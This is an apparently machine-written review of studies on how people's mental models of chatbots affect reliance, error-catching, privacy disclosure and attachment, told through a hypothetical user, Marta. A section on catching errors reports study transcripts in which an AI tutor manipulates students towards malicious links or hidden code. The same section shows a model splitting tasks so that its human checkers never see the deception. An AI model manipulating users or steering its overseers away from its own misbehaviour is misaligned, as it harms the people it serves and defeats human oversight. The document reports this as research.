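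Beliefs about other mental abilities seem to have a smaller effect. In the study with Theta, people who rated language models' cognitive capacities higher agreed with Theta more often, while ratings of emotional capacities didn't predict agreement. The published estimate implies that someone who would otherwise agree 75% of the time would agree about 78% of the time if she rated cognitive capacities one point higher. In the first study, the companion video raised these ratings by about half a point, so even if the ratings directly affect reliance, the video should have raised agreement by only one or two percentage points.

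With about 150 people in each group, Chen and colleagues could easily have missed an effect of that size. Agreement was 1.5 points higher in the companion group than the average across the other three, which matches the calculation but could also be chance. Their result rules out a large effect of a five-minute video on overall reliance. A small effect remains possible and could still matter across millions of users, and months of advertising that presents a chatbot as a friend could have a larger one.

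Most of these experiments also compare different people, so they can't show what happens when one person's view of an AI changes. The experiment with the two advisers comes closest, because the same participants treated advice from each differently. But they believed the advisers were separate, whereas Marta uses one chatbot and changes her mind about what it is. To test her case, researchers could give the same people equally accurate answers from a single chatbot over several days, introducing it as a calculator on some days and as a friend on others. If people switched to its answers more often on the calculator days, their shifting beliefs would be changing how far they relied on it.

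## How do users' mental models affect whether they catch errors?

Marta could come to harm over her discharge letter in two ways. The chatbot's summary might leave out a warning about her new tablets, and she might not check the letter for one. Psychologists call this an omission error, in which a person fails to notice something the machine also missed. Or the chatbot might tell her that chest pain is normal, and she might believe it even though the letter tells her to call an ambulance. This is a commission error, in which a person follows the machine when it is wrong. Automation bias can cause both errors.

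### Omission and commission in the cockpit

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes a classic experiment from the late 1990s in which 80 undergraduates used a simplified flight simulator. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, and press a button when they passed a marker on a map or when a gauge went into the red. Half had a computer aid that announced these events and indicated which button to press. The researchers told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the map and gauges were always right. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six.

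| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, of the 6 the aid failed to announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | None given |
| Correct responses, of 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid improved performance overall but led students into errors they would hardly ever have made alone. Too much faith in the aid doesn't seem to explain this, because students underestimated its accuracy. They estimated afterwards that about 82% of its instructions had been right, when 94% were. They knew the aid made mistakes, but they often didn't check its instructions against the gauges.

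Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" followed more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66). Those who thought it had given more wrong instructions followed fewer (a correlation of -0.44), although Skitka's text describes the opposite relationship. The students answered after flying, so those who had relied on the aid may have been describing what they did. But a person's view of who is responsible for watching the gauges may matter more than whether she thinks of the aid as a machine. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) compares the effect to social loafing, people's tendency to make less effort in a group. If the comparison is right, a user who sees a chatbot as a colleague might leave part of the checking to it.

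Professional pilots made commission errors too. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely warned of an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators would also show a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down anyway, then wrote on a questionnaire that the warning alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

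The pilots who shut down the engine may have believed they were following their own rule, even though their actions appear to conflict with it. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that pilots who described their decisions were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. If the pilots who shut down the engine made the same mistake, they applied their rule consistently but to evidence that was not there.

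In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka's team tried to reduce the errors. Neither adding a second crew member nor displaying the word "Verify" with every instruction made a difference. Students who learned about the two kinds of error beforehand followed 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. People can check an instruction when it appears, but they have to keep watching all the time to catch an event that nothing alerts them to.

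### Learning where a system fails

Users can't check every answer, so they need to know which ones to doubt. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) call the line between the cases a system gets right and those it gets wrong its "error boundary". They used an online game to study how people learn this boundary. In the game, an AI called Marvin classifies objects on an assembly line as defective or not. A player who accepts Marvin's answer wins 4 cents if it is right and loses 16 cents if it is wrong. The player can instead press a button to get the correct answer, but this earns nothing.

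If Marvin is right 80% of the time, a player who always accepts earns, on average per object:

0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents

Knowing Marvin's overall accuracy therefore doesn't help her earn anything. A player who knows that all of Marvin's mistakes are on, say, small circles can accept its answer on every other object and earn 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 cents per object.

Players learned simple boundaries by trial and error. One player, whose AI, Marvin, failed on small circles, first worked out that it failed on small red ones. She then lost money on small blue ones, learned to reject those too, and made another mistake on a red one. She concluded that colour was irrelevant only after that mistake. For part of the game, her beliefs changed from round to round because she was learning.

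Players did worse when the boundary combined more conditions or when the objects had more visible features. They did worst when Marvin's errors were partly random. In that version, Marvin got 85% of the objects inside the boundary wrong and 15% of those outside it, and the share of players making the best choice stayed near 50%. Bansal and colleagues discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of players to remove people who weren't trying, so ordinary users may learn more slowly than these results suggest.

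A chatbot's errors are probably more like those in the random version than the ones tied to small circles. The same chatbot may answer a question correctly and then get it wrong when the user words it differently. It also rarely gives users the immediate, reliable feedback that the players got after every choice. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little research has compared how different patterns of AI error affect the people working with a system.

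### When an update breaks what people learned

A user who has learned where an AI makes mistakes can lose that advantage when the AI is updated, even if the update makes it more accurate. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal and colleagues had people play 150 rounds with an AI called Marvin, and replaced it after the 75th with a version that was right 85% of the time instead of 80%. Some players got a version that made mistakes only where the old one had, and they earned more than players who got no update. Others got a version that made mistakes in new places, and they earned less than players who got no update.

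The paper illustrates the danger with a doctor who uses an AI system to predict which patients will need to return to hospital. The system is 95% accurate, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes errors on elderly patients. If she sees 1,000 patients with each version, the old one makes 50 errors and the new one makes 20. If she double-checks every younger patient and no elderly ones, she could catch all 50 of the old errors if they all concerned younger patients, but she will catch none of the 20 new errors if they all concern elderly patients.

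The doctor misses the errors because her mental model stays consistent throughout. If someone told her that the system had changed, she would do better to become less sure of her model.

Developers can measure the problem before they release an update. The compatibility score is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right:

C = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version got right)

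When Bansal and colleagues retrained a simple model that predicts deaths in hospital, it improved overall but got 60% of the old version's correct cases wrong. They had trained the first version on 200 examples and the second on 5,000, a bigger jump than most updates involve. They also showed that adding a moderate penalty for new errors during training often made updates more compatible with the old version, with little loss of accuracy. Companies regularly replace the models behind their chatbots, so experience with last year's version can mislead users about this year's.

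### Catching a language model's mistakes

People who supervise a language model often can't buy the right answer whenever they like, as Marvin's players could, and may not know it themselves. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested whether people could improve on the answers of GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. The questions ranged from graduate-level science to long stories and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving someone. The researchers selected the questions on which the model was least confident, where human help should have been most useful. Some participants answered these alone, and others first saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each.

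| On 122 low-confidence questions | Model right (46) | Model wrong (76) |
|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy alone | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| People's accuracy with suggestions | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Adopted a suggestion | 77% | 61% |

When the model was wrong, participants still adopted a suggestion in 61% of cases, which Xu and colleagues describe as adopting incorrect answers more often than not. But 22% of those adopted suggestions were right, presumably because the model's second answer was sometimes correct, so participants may have adopted a wrong answer in only about 48% of cases.

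People answering alone got only 19% of these questions right, so the suggestions didn't make people less accurate on them. Many who took the wrong suggestion would have been wrong anyway. The study is therefore better evidence that people failed to catch the model's errors than that the suggestions caused mistakes people would otherwise have avoided. Xu and colleagues did find individual questions that most people answered correctly alone but incorrectly with suggestions. Some of these were tedious, such as deeply nested logic puzzles, and people seem to have accepted the suggested answer to avoid the work.

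The participants weren't asked what they thought the model was, so the study can't show whether a different mental model would have helped. It probably wouldn't have on many of these questions, because the participants weren't experts, and a sceptical user who can't solve a chemistry problem still can't tell which answer is wrong.

People did better at judging whether an AI assistant was misbehaving. In one set of transcripts, an AI tutor sometimes tried to get a student to click a suspicious link, run hidden code or find someone's email address. Working alone, people judged 83% of these transcripts correctly, about the same as the 82% the model judged correctly. People were good at spotting social manipulation, while the model was good at detecting technical threats.

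This ability didn't help when people weren't asked the right question. In another version of the study, GPT-5-mini split each task into smaller questions and passed the ones it was unsure about to people. It turned one conversation, in which the tutor was steering a student towards a malicious link, into ten questions about gardening and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. This version got every deception transcript in the test wrong. Similarly, someone who thinks of a chatbot only as a source of gardening advice might check its facts about weeds but never question why it is steering her towards a link.

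### Who checks, and whether it helps

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, recorded which web pages 199 people opened while they answered six factual questions with a chatbot's help. The chatbot gave each participant three right answers and three wrong ones. One question was which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The right answer was a tigress from Champawat in India, but the chatbot told some participants that it was a mosquito. Participants could look things up elsewhere at any time.

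Most participants were consistent across the six questions. To check the answers, 82 opened an ordinary website (one that wasn't itself an AI tool) every time, 63 never did, and 54 did for only some questions. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open a website. Whether an answer was right or wrong made no detectable difference, but participants checked a little more when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot.

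Participants who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot rejected more of its wrong answers but also more of its right ones. Participants who knew more about AI did better when the chatbot was wrong, although they didn't check more often. They may have been better at judging what they found when they did check.

Opening more ordinary websites did not make people more accurate. This may be because Yazan and colleagues looked for subjects on which online sources conflict. They also used the most common misleading answer from search results as the chatbot's wrong answer, so a quick search could easily have confirmed the mistake. Checking would probably have helped more on questions with clearer answers.

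Half of the participants had a warm version of the chatbot, which greeted questions with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. They opened websites about as often as participants with the neutral version but agreed with more of the chatbot's wrong answers. The estimate implies that someone with a 50% chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would have about a 67% chance of accepting it from the warm one. Warmth had a significant effect only when the chatbot was wrong, as Yazan and colleagues emphasise, but the estimated effect was almost as large when it was right and just missed significance. Warmth may therefore make people more likely to agree with the chatbot in general, which does harm only when the chatbot is wrong.

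### What people make of an obvious error

Even when an error is impossible to miss, users may interpret it differently. In *How do people react to ChatGPT's unpredictable behavior?*, Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro (2025) had 20 people use ChatGPT 3.5 until it produced meaningless replies, then interviewed them. Experienced users saw an error, while novices saw the system acting on its own. Participants' idea of ChatGPT also changed abruptly, from seeming soothing and polite to seeming like an unfamiliar "alien" or a human-like being that might be hostile to humankind.

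Sudden fear could make people more vigilant, but it wouldn't help them much in choosing which answers to check. A meaningless reply isn't evidence that the system has intentions, and a system can get a drug dose wrong without ever producing nonsense. The experienced users explained the nonsense more accurately, but they could also dismiss a fault as a glitch and carry on. Rapp and colleagues did not test whether either group later caught more errors.

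Catching an error doesn't necessarily put people off using a system either. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT*, which analysed chat logs from 36 undergraduates, reports that apologies from ChatGPT were the strongest predictor of a student using it more the following week. The paper suggests that students find it rewarding when the system admits a mistake and helps to repair it. They may have thought better of the system after a mistake, like Marta, who forgave her chatbot for adding up her receipts wrongly.

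### The gap between confidence and accuracy

Most of a chatbot's errors are less conspicuous than nonsense, so users have to judge how likely each answer is to be right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) measured how well they do this. The researchers grouped answers by how confident people were in them and compared each group's average confidence with the share of answers that were right. They combined the gaps into one figure, the expected calibration error, where N is the number of answers and n is the number in each group:

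ECE = sum over groups of (n / N) × |share right − average confidence|

If people are 80% confident in a group of answers and 60% of the answers are right, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 20 percentage points. This gap was much larger for people reading the models' usual explanations than for the models' own confidence scores. On multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated the models' accuracy. The confidence scores therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but readers didn't get it from the explanations.

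Skitka's students, by contrast, underrated their aid. One possible reason for the difference is that a fluent explanation makes a wrong answer look right. *New sources of inaccuracy*, a framework for studying AI errors, likewise suggests that an authoritative style may invite trust or shallow reading. An unsure person may hesitate or frown, but a chatbot gives few such signs. Asking it how sure it is may not help much. In a study by Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, described in Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, an earlier version of Google's Gemini recognised fewer than one of 20 sketches on average, but afterwards estimated that it had recognised more than 14.

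Current models differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, uses its AA-Omniscience test to measure how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at maximum effort, guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reported rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

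Suppose two models each know the answers to 50 of 100 questions. The first guesses on 59% of the rest, so it gives 50 right answers and 29.5 wrong ones, and about 37% of its answers are wrong. The second guesses on 4% of the rest, so it gives only two wrong answers, and about 4% of its answers are wrong. A user who believes that "AI makes things up when it doesn't know" would be right to doubt the first model but would waste a lot of time checking the second.

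No single belief about how far to trust "AI" can be accurate for two chatbots that differ in reliability. A user might learn over several months how far to trust one chatbot, then install another and carry over the same habits, even though the beliefs behind them are wrong for the new one.

### When switching between framings causes errors

A simple calculation shows when inconsistency makes a user miss more errors. A chatbot gives her 100 answers, of which 10 are wrong. For 50 of them she sees it as a machine and checks 90%, and for the other 50 she sees it as a colleague and checks 20%. She can't tell in advance which answers are wrong, but checking an answer always reveals an error. On average, she misses:

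0.1 × (errors in the machine half) + 0.8 × (errors in the colleague half)

A second user checks 55% of the answers throughout, so both check 55 answers in total.

| Errors in machine half | Errors in colleague half | Missed by the user who switches | Missed by the steady user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.5 + 4.0 = 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.2 + 6.4 = 6.6 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.8 + 1.6 = 2.4 | 4.5 |

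Inconsistency does harm when users are less vigilant where errors are more common. If errors are spread evenly, switching makes no difference, and if most of them fall in the machine half, the user who switches catches more than the steady user. The best players of the Marvin game also checked only some objects, because they had learned where the errors were.

A consistent mental model wouldn't protect a user who checks too little. A user who always saw the AI as a colleague, and checked 20% of its answers, would miss eight errors. If she always saw it as a machine, she would miss only one, but she would have to check 90 answers.

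The example probably exaggerates the cost of switching, because real differences in checking are likely to be smaller. The video that explained how a language model works, for instance, made viewers only slightly warier of self-contradictory answers. Checking also doesn't always reveal an error, as the participants who looked up man-eating animals found. If g is the difference between the two checking rates and d is the share of errors that checking reveals, the user who switches misses this many more errors than the steady one:

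d × g × (errors in the colleague half − 5)

The worst case in the table gives 1 × 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 extra errors. If she checked 60% of answers in one half and 50% in the other, and checking revealed only half of the errors, there would be 0.5 × 0.1 × 3 = 0.15 extra errors.

None of these studies measured users' framing, their checking and the chatbot's errors together, so we don't know whether errors are more common where people check less. The answer may depend on what makes a user switch framings. If a wrong answer makes her think of the chatbot as a machine that can break down, she will check more just when it is proving unreliable. If its friendly tone makes her think of it as a colleague, her checking may be unrelated to its reliability. Users who think of machines as reliable, like calculators, could instead check less when they see the chatbot as a machine and more when they see it as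 a colleague.

Marta's habits could lead her to miss serious errors. She might check the chatbot's sums carefully after the trouble with her receipts, but accept without checking what it says about her symptoms late at night, when it feels like a friend. If the chatbot is now better at sums than at medicine, she is checking the answers that are less likely to be wrong.

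## Why do people confide in chatbots whose privacy they doubt?

Many people discuss their health and money with chatbots although they doubt that the conversations will stay private. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 300 ChatGPT users in the US, 82% of whom rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. Yet 47% had used ChatGPT for advice on health or wellness, 35% for personal finances, 27% for mental health support and 13% for legal guidance. Respondents' average agreement that their chats would stay private was 40 on a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree).

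At least 29% of respondents must have both regarded chatbot conversations as sensitive and discussed their health in one (82 + 47 − 100 = 29). These answers can be consistent, because a question about vitamins counts as health advice, and information can be sensitive without being likely to leak. Answers about privacy also varied widely, so a sizeable minority probably expected their chats to stay private. Tran and colleagues don't report whether the people who doubted their privacy were the ones who confided.

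The same people were protective of other data. Their average willingness to let a chatbot read their email was 17 out of 100 in return for more personalized answers, and 25 in return for a subscription worth $200 a month. They were more guarded about email perhaps partly because access to an inbox is a single, obvious request, whereas a chat builds up one message at a time.

The pattern also appears outside the United States. *PrivacySIM* (2026) describes a survey of 846 adults in China by Liu and colleagues, in which many people who said they were very concerned about privacy still gave chatbots personal information. Their reasons were convenience and a belief, sometimes mistaken, that the chatbot would keep it confidential.

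### What users think happens to their data

In the summer of 2023, Zhang, Yao and colleagues asked 19 chatbot users to draw what happens to a message after they send it (*"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, 2024). Eight thought the system looked up keywords on the internet or in a database and combined the results, and four had almost no idea how it worked. The six who knew that a model generates the answer word by word all had technical backgrounds.

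Some of the drawings left out the risk that a language model can memorise parts of its training data and repeat them to other people. Eight users thought the company used their messages only to judge the quality of the chatbot's answers, so they found it hard to see how a detail such as a zip code could turn up in somebody else's conversation. Fourteen of the 19 users had never heard of the setting that stopped OpenAI from training on their chats.

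Correcting the mistake made little difference. The researchers explained memorisation to the 16 people who hadn't brought it up, and only four became more concerned. Three of them said they might change what they shared. Most of the others thought that they hadn't typed anything sensitive or that nobody could trace it to them.

Users are also unsure what a chatbot remembers. For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in China. Some thought a chatbot's memory lasted only as long as the chat window, while others thought their conversations became training data for the model. People with the first belief might assume that closing the window deletes what they typed, and people with the second might withhold the same information.

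People who use chatbots for emotional support have more to lose, but they weren't much better informed. For *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT for their mental health. Seventeen had only a vague notion of how companies stored or used what they typed, and 13 said they never read privacy policies. Ten took precautions, such as leaving out names. One woman asked the chatbot to tell a story about a 65-year-old character and discussed her own problems as if they were the character's. The other 11 took no precautions, and nobody in the study wanted to stop using their chatbot.

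In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) spent six months studying 18 Americans who used chatbots for emotional support, drawing on interviews, diaries and focus groups. Participants who knew more about how companies handle data were not consistently more worried or more cautious.

However, both studies recruited only current users. This excluded anyone who had given up chatbots after learning how companies handle chats, so it isn't surprising that nobody wanted to stop. For the same reason, knowledge may change behaviour more than Vecchione and colleagues' results suggest. Their study also had too few participants to detect anything but a strong relationship between knowledge and behaviour.

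### Four reasons to confide

The interviews suggest four reasons, besides any attachment to the chatbot, why people confide despite their doubts. One is that a machine can't judge them. A young woman told Kwesi and colleagues that she felt safer describing traumatic experiences to ChatGPT because it "isn't an actual person". Vecchione and colleagues interviewed someone who felt judged when talking to other people, even while believing that they weren't judging, but didn't feel judged when talking to a chatbot.

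Another reason is that people expect a sympathetic listener to keep a confidence. Seven of Kwesi and colleagues' 21 interviewees assumed that HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of medical records, covered their chats. The law applies to healthcare providers and certain businesses that work with them, but not to most general-purpose chatbots. Another interviewee expected Google's Gemini to be intelligent enough to recognise health information as sensitive and protect it.

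These two reasons depend on opposite views of the chatbot. Someone who always saw it as a machine would expect neither judgement nor discretion from it, while someone who always saw it as a therapist would expect discretion but might be embarrassed. A user who switches between the two views can expect discretion without judgement, and so has less reason to hold back than someone who keeps to either one.

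One college student in Kwesi and colleagues' study came close to doing this. She couldn't afford a counsellor and was looking for "things that didn't feel like therapy". But when the interviewer asked about confidentiality, she recalled the documents her therapists had asked her to sign, and assumed she had accepted something similar when she clicked to agree to ChatGPT's terms. She was wrong about the terms, but her two statements are compatible, since a service could feel nothing like therapy and still have a therapist's duty of confidentiality.

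A third reason is urgency, which doesn't depend on what users think the chatbot is. Seven of the 11 people who took no precautions told Kwesi and colleagues that immediate relief mattered more to them than a distant risk. The college student asked, "How can I help myself right now?" Kwesi and colleagues point out that even moderate anxiety or depression can make people less inclined to look for information, so the users with the most to hide may be the least likely to read about who can see what they share.

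Finally, some people think that one message among millions is safe. A man who discussed his weight with a chatbot called Pi said that his life was "nothing special" and that anyone who broke into his data would be disappointed. He may be right about an intruder who reads chats one by one, but software can search millions of conversations for people with a particular health problem, however ordinary their lives are.

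### Does it help to think nobody is listening?

In 2014 a team led by Gale Lucas at the University of Southern California tested whether people tell a machine more because it can't judge them. Hatmaker reports in *Study shows you're more honest with a virtual doctor* that 239 adults came to a laboratory, where a virtual human (a computer-generated character) interviewed them as a clinic would interview new patients. The researchers led some participants to believe that they were dealing only with a computer, and others to believe that a person was involved.

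People who thought they were talking only to a computer disclosed more and were less afraid to do so, according to Pacific Standard's *I'd Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?* The researchers chose which people to tell this, so the difference can't be due to shy people preferring computers.

But the instructions changed people's beliefs about both what the interviewer was and whether a person might be listening. USC Today describes the result as greater honesty when people believed no human observer was present. Lucas's team likewise attributed it to "the sense that no one is observing or judging". If so, users find a machine reassuring only while they think no person will read the conversation. Marta's belief that her chatbot is only a program would then make her more open partly because she hasn't considered that the company's staff might read her conversations.

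Later evidence is mixed. *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots* cites one study in which people felt less tense with a robot than with a human, and another in which they told a human more than they told a robot. Feeling at ease and revealing more are therefore separate effects. Findings on human-like design also conflict. Zhang, Yao and colleagues concluded that human-like conversation drew out more sensitive information, but *From robots to chatbots*, a review, describes an experiment in which people disclosed less to a counselling chatbot when a visual cue made its interface more human-like.

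In *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* (2026), 373 people each consulted a chatbot, a human who typed through a computer, or a human face to face. The three groups did not differ significantly on one of the outcomes before adjustment for age and gender. But the people who typed to a human agreed almost as strongly as the chatbot users that they had been talking to a machine. Comparing those two groups therefore provides little evidence about the effect of believing that one's listener is a machine.

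### How much people reveal

Surveys and interviews depend on what people remember and admit. *Chatbot Confessions* (2026), by Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues, instead analysed 100,342 real conversations with ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Gemini. Their software first searched for items with a fixed format, such as phone numbers, then used a language model to look for less obvious disclosures. It found privacy risks in 8,131 conversations, or 8%. Details that identified the user made up 49% of what it found and locations 40%, while financial, health and login details made up 3% or 4% each.

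The conversations weren't representative, because the researchers could collect only those for which users had created public links that search engines then indexed. People presumably avoid creating a link to a conversation about their depression, so the figures probably understate how much people confide in private. But some users may have shared a chat to get help with a personal problem. The software also matched expert judgements only 77.5% of the time, so the 8% is a rough estimate.

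In longer conversations, 60% of the disclosures came in the last quarter, compared with the 25% expected at a steady rate. Mollaeefar and colleagues suggest that users may gradually forget about privacy. People may also start with a general question and add personal details when the first answer is too vague to help. Zhang, Yao and colleagues found that chatbots sometimes ask for these details. When one of their interviewees told ChatGPT that he missed his dead brother, it asked him to say more, and he recalled that it "wanted to know everything."

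Leaving out names doesn't solve the problem, because a reader can infer a lot from the rest of the conversation. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) had a language model play 240 people, with profiles based on a US health survey, in conversations with a chatbot. They instructed the model playing each person to treat personal information as private and not volunteer it. A separate model then read each conversation and tried to guess 21 facts about the person, such as age, occupation and use of medication.

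The second model could infer between 33% and 41% of each profile, or about seven to nine of the 21 facts, and its first guess at these was right 76.5% of the time. All but one of the conversations exposed at least one sensitive fact about mental health, though this is less striking because every conversation was about mental health. The people were simulated, and real users might reveal more or less. Still, short conversations exposed about as much as long ones, which counts against the idea that a brief chat is safe.

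### What companies and courts can do with a chat

*You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) compared the published policies and settings of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek in February 2026. The table compares some of its findings with beliefs held by users in the interviews.

| What some users believed | What the companies' terms allowed |
|---|---|
| Nobody will read my chats | All five companies could have people read them, and only Gemini warned users of this in the chat interface |
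| My messages only show whether an answer was good | All five trained models on consumer chats unless the user opted out |
| Once I opt out, my chats won't be used for training | With at least two of the services, clicking thumbs up or down on an answer could cancel the opt-out for that whole conversation |
| The chatbot forgets everything when I close the window | One service stored chats for 30 days, or for five years if the user agreed to training |
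| The company won't use my chats for marketing | OpenAI had begun testing adverts in ChatGPT for some US users, and could choose them using past chats |

Users were sometimes too pessimistic. One of Kwesi and colleagues' interviewees assumed that ChatGPT's owner probably sold whatever she said about her mental health, but all five companies promise not to sell users' data, and Christakis considers these promises genuine. He studied the companies' stated practices, not their systems, and the companies may have changed their terms since February. Still, users who count on no human reading their chats are relying on something that none of the five companies promised.

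A promise not to sell data also doesn't keep it out of court. Vecchione and colleagues note that lawyers can subpoena chatbot conversations, meaning they can legally demand them as evidence. Whether a court may then use them depends partly on privilege, a rule that lets people keep certain confidential communications out of legal proceedings. Privilege traditionally covers communications with particular kinds of professionals, such as lawyers or therapists, rather than particular topics. A woman who tells her lawyer about a dispute with her landlord has that protection, but she can't assume she has it if she types the same words to a chatbot that sounds like a lawyer.

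### A warning before the message goes

If people confide because they have weighed the risks and accepted them, a reminder of the risks shouldn't change what they do. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) had ten computer science students use a copy of ChatGPT for tasks such as summarising emails and searching a housing contract. The researchers had planted names, addresses and social security numbers in the documents, and asked the students to treat the information as real, without mentioning privacy.

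In the first session, none of the students disguised any details or opened the privacy settings, and only one tried to leave out anything sensitive. In the second session, a panel appeared whenever a student tried to send certain kinds of personal information. It listed each item and offered to remove it, replace it with a fake or make it vaguer. Nine students used the chatbot for the main tasks or otherwise tried to send flagged details through it. Three of them disguised everything the panel listed, five disguised some of it and one sent it all unchanged.

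One student, who had shown no concern about privacy in the first session, saw a social security number in the panel and said, "I do not want my SSN going anywhere." He apparently had this preference all along but wasn't thinking about it while he worked. On this evidence, people may share things they consider private because they are concentrating on something else, even if their beliefs about the chatbot are consistent.

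The experiment had no control group, and the session with the panel always came second, so some students may have become more careful because they had worked out what the researchers were studying. The documents also weren't the students' own. People might guard their own secrets more closely, or be less willing to disguise details when they badly need a good answer.

The panel may also have given students a false sense of security. The researchers designed it to ignore some sensitive details, such as bank account numbers, and included a warning that it might miss things. Four students noticed such details or suspected they were there, but did nothing about them. Only one looked for them and removed them. Another student said she would opt out of letting the company train on her chats, but decided not to after reading ChatGPT's description of the setting.

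In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), all ten student participants said they could protect themselves by leaving information out, before they had tried any privacy tools. The study's privacy panel therefore probably helped mainly by reminding people at the right moment and saving them effort.

### Is it a reasonable trade?

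Researchers call the mismatch between people's privacy concerns and their behaviour the "privacy paradox". Kwesi and colleagues cite the legal scholar Daniel Solove, who warns that the term oversimplifies decisions that depend heavily on context. Someone can value privacy in general and still decide that a particular answer is worth the risk. A man interviewed by Zhang, Yao and colleagues, who had asked ChatGPT about his medical results, called the trade-off "a fair game".

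Applied to a single detail, the argument is that sharing it is reasonable if:

b + e > p × h

Here b is how much the detail improves the answer, e is the effort saved by not removing it, p is the probability that it reaches someone who could use it against the user, and h is the resulting harm. Marta's diagnosis and the names of her tablets pass this test easily if she needs to understand her discharge letter tonight, because the chatbot can't explain the letter without them. Her name and date of birth don't improve the answer (b = 0), so the only reason to leave them in is to save the few seconds it would take to delete them.

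The reply therefore justifies only some of what people confide. Zhang, Yao and colleagues found that one user had pasted code containing phone numbers into ChatGPT to have it fixed, though the numbers weren't needed for the fix. But 15 of the 19 people they interviewed had at some point removed or altered personal details before sending a message, or asked only for general advice. In a survey reported in *Chatbot-assisted self-assessment (CASA)*, people were more comfortable giving a chatbot sensitive health information than details that identified them. This preference roughly fits the formula, although a company can usually link a chat to the user's account even without those details.

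Users can also judge the trade well only if they estimate p accurately. The seven people who thought that HIPAA protected their chats underestimated the risk they were taking. Many users never make an estimate. Most of Vecchione and colleagues' participants had started with work or study tasks and drifted into personal matters, some so gradually that they didn't notice and so never decided to accept the risk.

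Tran and colleagues' survey suggests that users care about being asked. Each respondent rated 30 imaginary cases in which someone else received their ChatGPT conversations. Their ratings did not detectably differ between hospitals and technology companies, or between research and advertising. Respondents found the sharing less acceptable if nobody had told them about the data collection, but only by about four points out of 100, and they disliked most of the cases anyway.

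For people with nowhere else to turn, giving up privacy for help can be reasonable even when it's a bad trade. About half of Kwesi and colleagues' interviewees said that professional help was too expensive or otherwise out of reach, and one of Vecchione and colleagues' participants couldn't pay $200 for therapy. Vecchione and colleagues call this a "deficit of options" and argue that telling such people about the risks won't help much, because they already know them. They can leave a name out of a message and still get help, but they can't leave out the problem itself.

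## Does attachment to a chatbot change how people judge it?

Attachment can strongly affect how people react when a company changes or withdraws their chatbot. It is much less clear whether attachment makes them worse at catching the chatbot's mistakes. Researchers have asked attached users how lonely they are and how much they depend on the chatbot, but rarely whether they noticed a wrong answer.

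### A bond with something that answers back

In 1956, Donald Horton and R. Richard Wohl named the one-sided intimacy that audiences felt with radio and television performers "parasocial interaction." AURA Lab's *parasocial interaction*, a university reference page, says they based the idea on observing performers, not on experiments. It gives the example of a viewer who talks back to a newsreader, trusts his account of events more than a stranger's, and may grieve when he retires, although he doesn't know her. Her trust may be reasonable if he has been right for years, or it may come only from familiarity.

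Researchers disagree about whether the idea of a parasocial relationship fits chatbots. Some reject it because a chatbot responds to what the user types, whereas a newsreader can't hear the viewer. Liu reviewed the research in *Is Interaction Between Human and Artificial Intelligence-Driven Agents (Para)Social?* According to *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026), Liu agrees that chatbots are more responsive than Horton and Wohl's performers, but warns researchers not to conclude that the relationship is truly mutual.

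Both points can be right. A chatbot responds to Marta, but that doesn't show that it cares whether she recovers. Its responsiveness matters most for oversight because, unlike a newsreader who reads the same words to every viewer, a chatbot can fit its answer to what Marta seems to want to hear about her symptoms.

### Knowing that it is software

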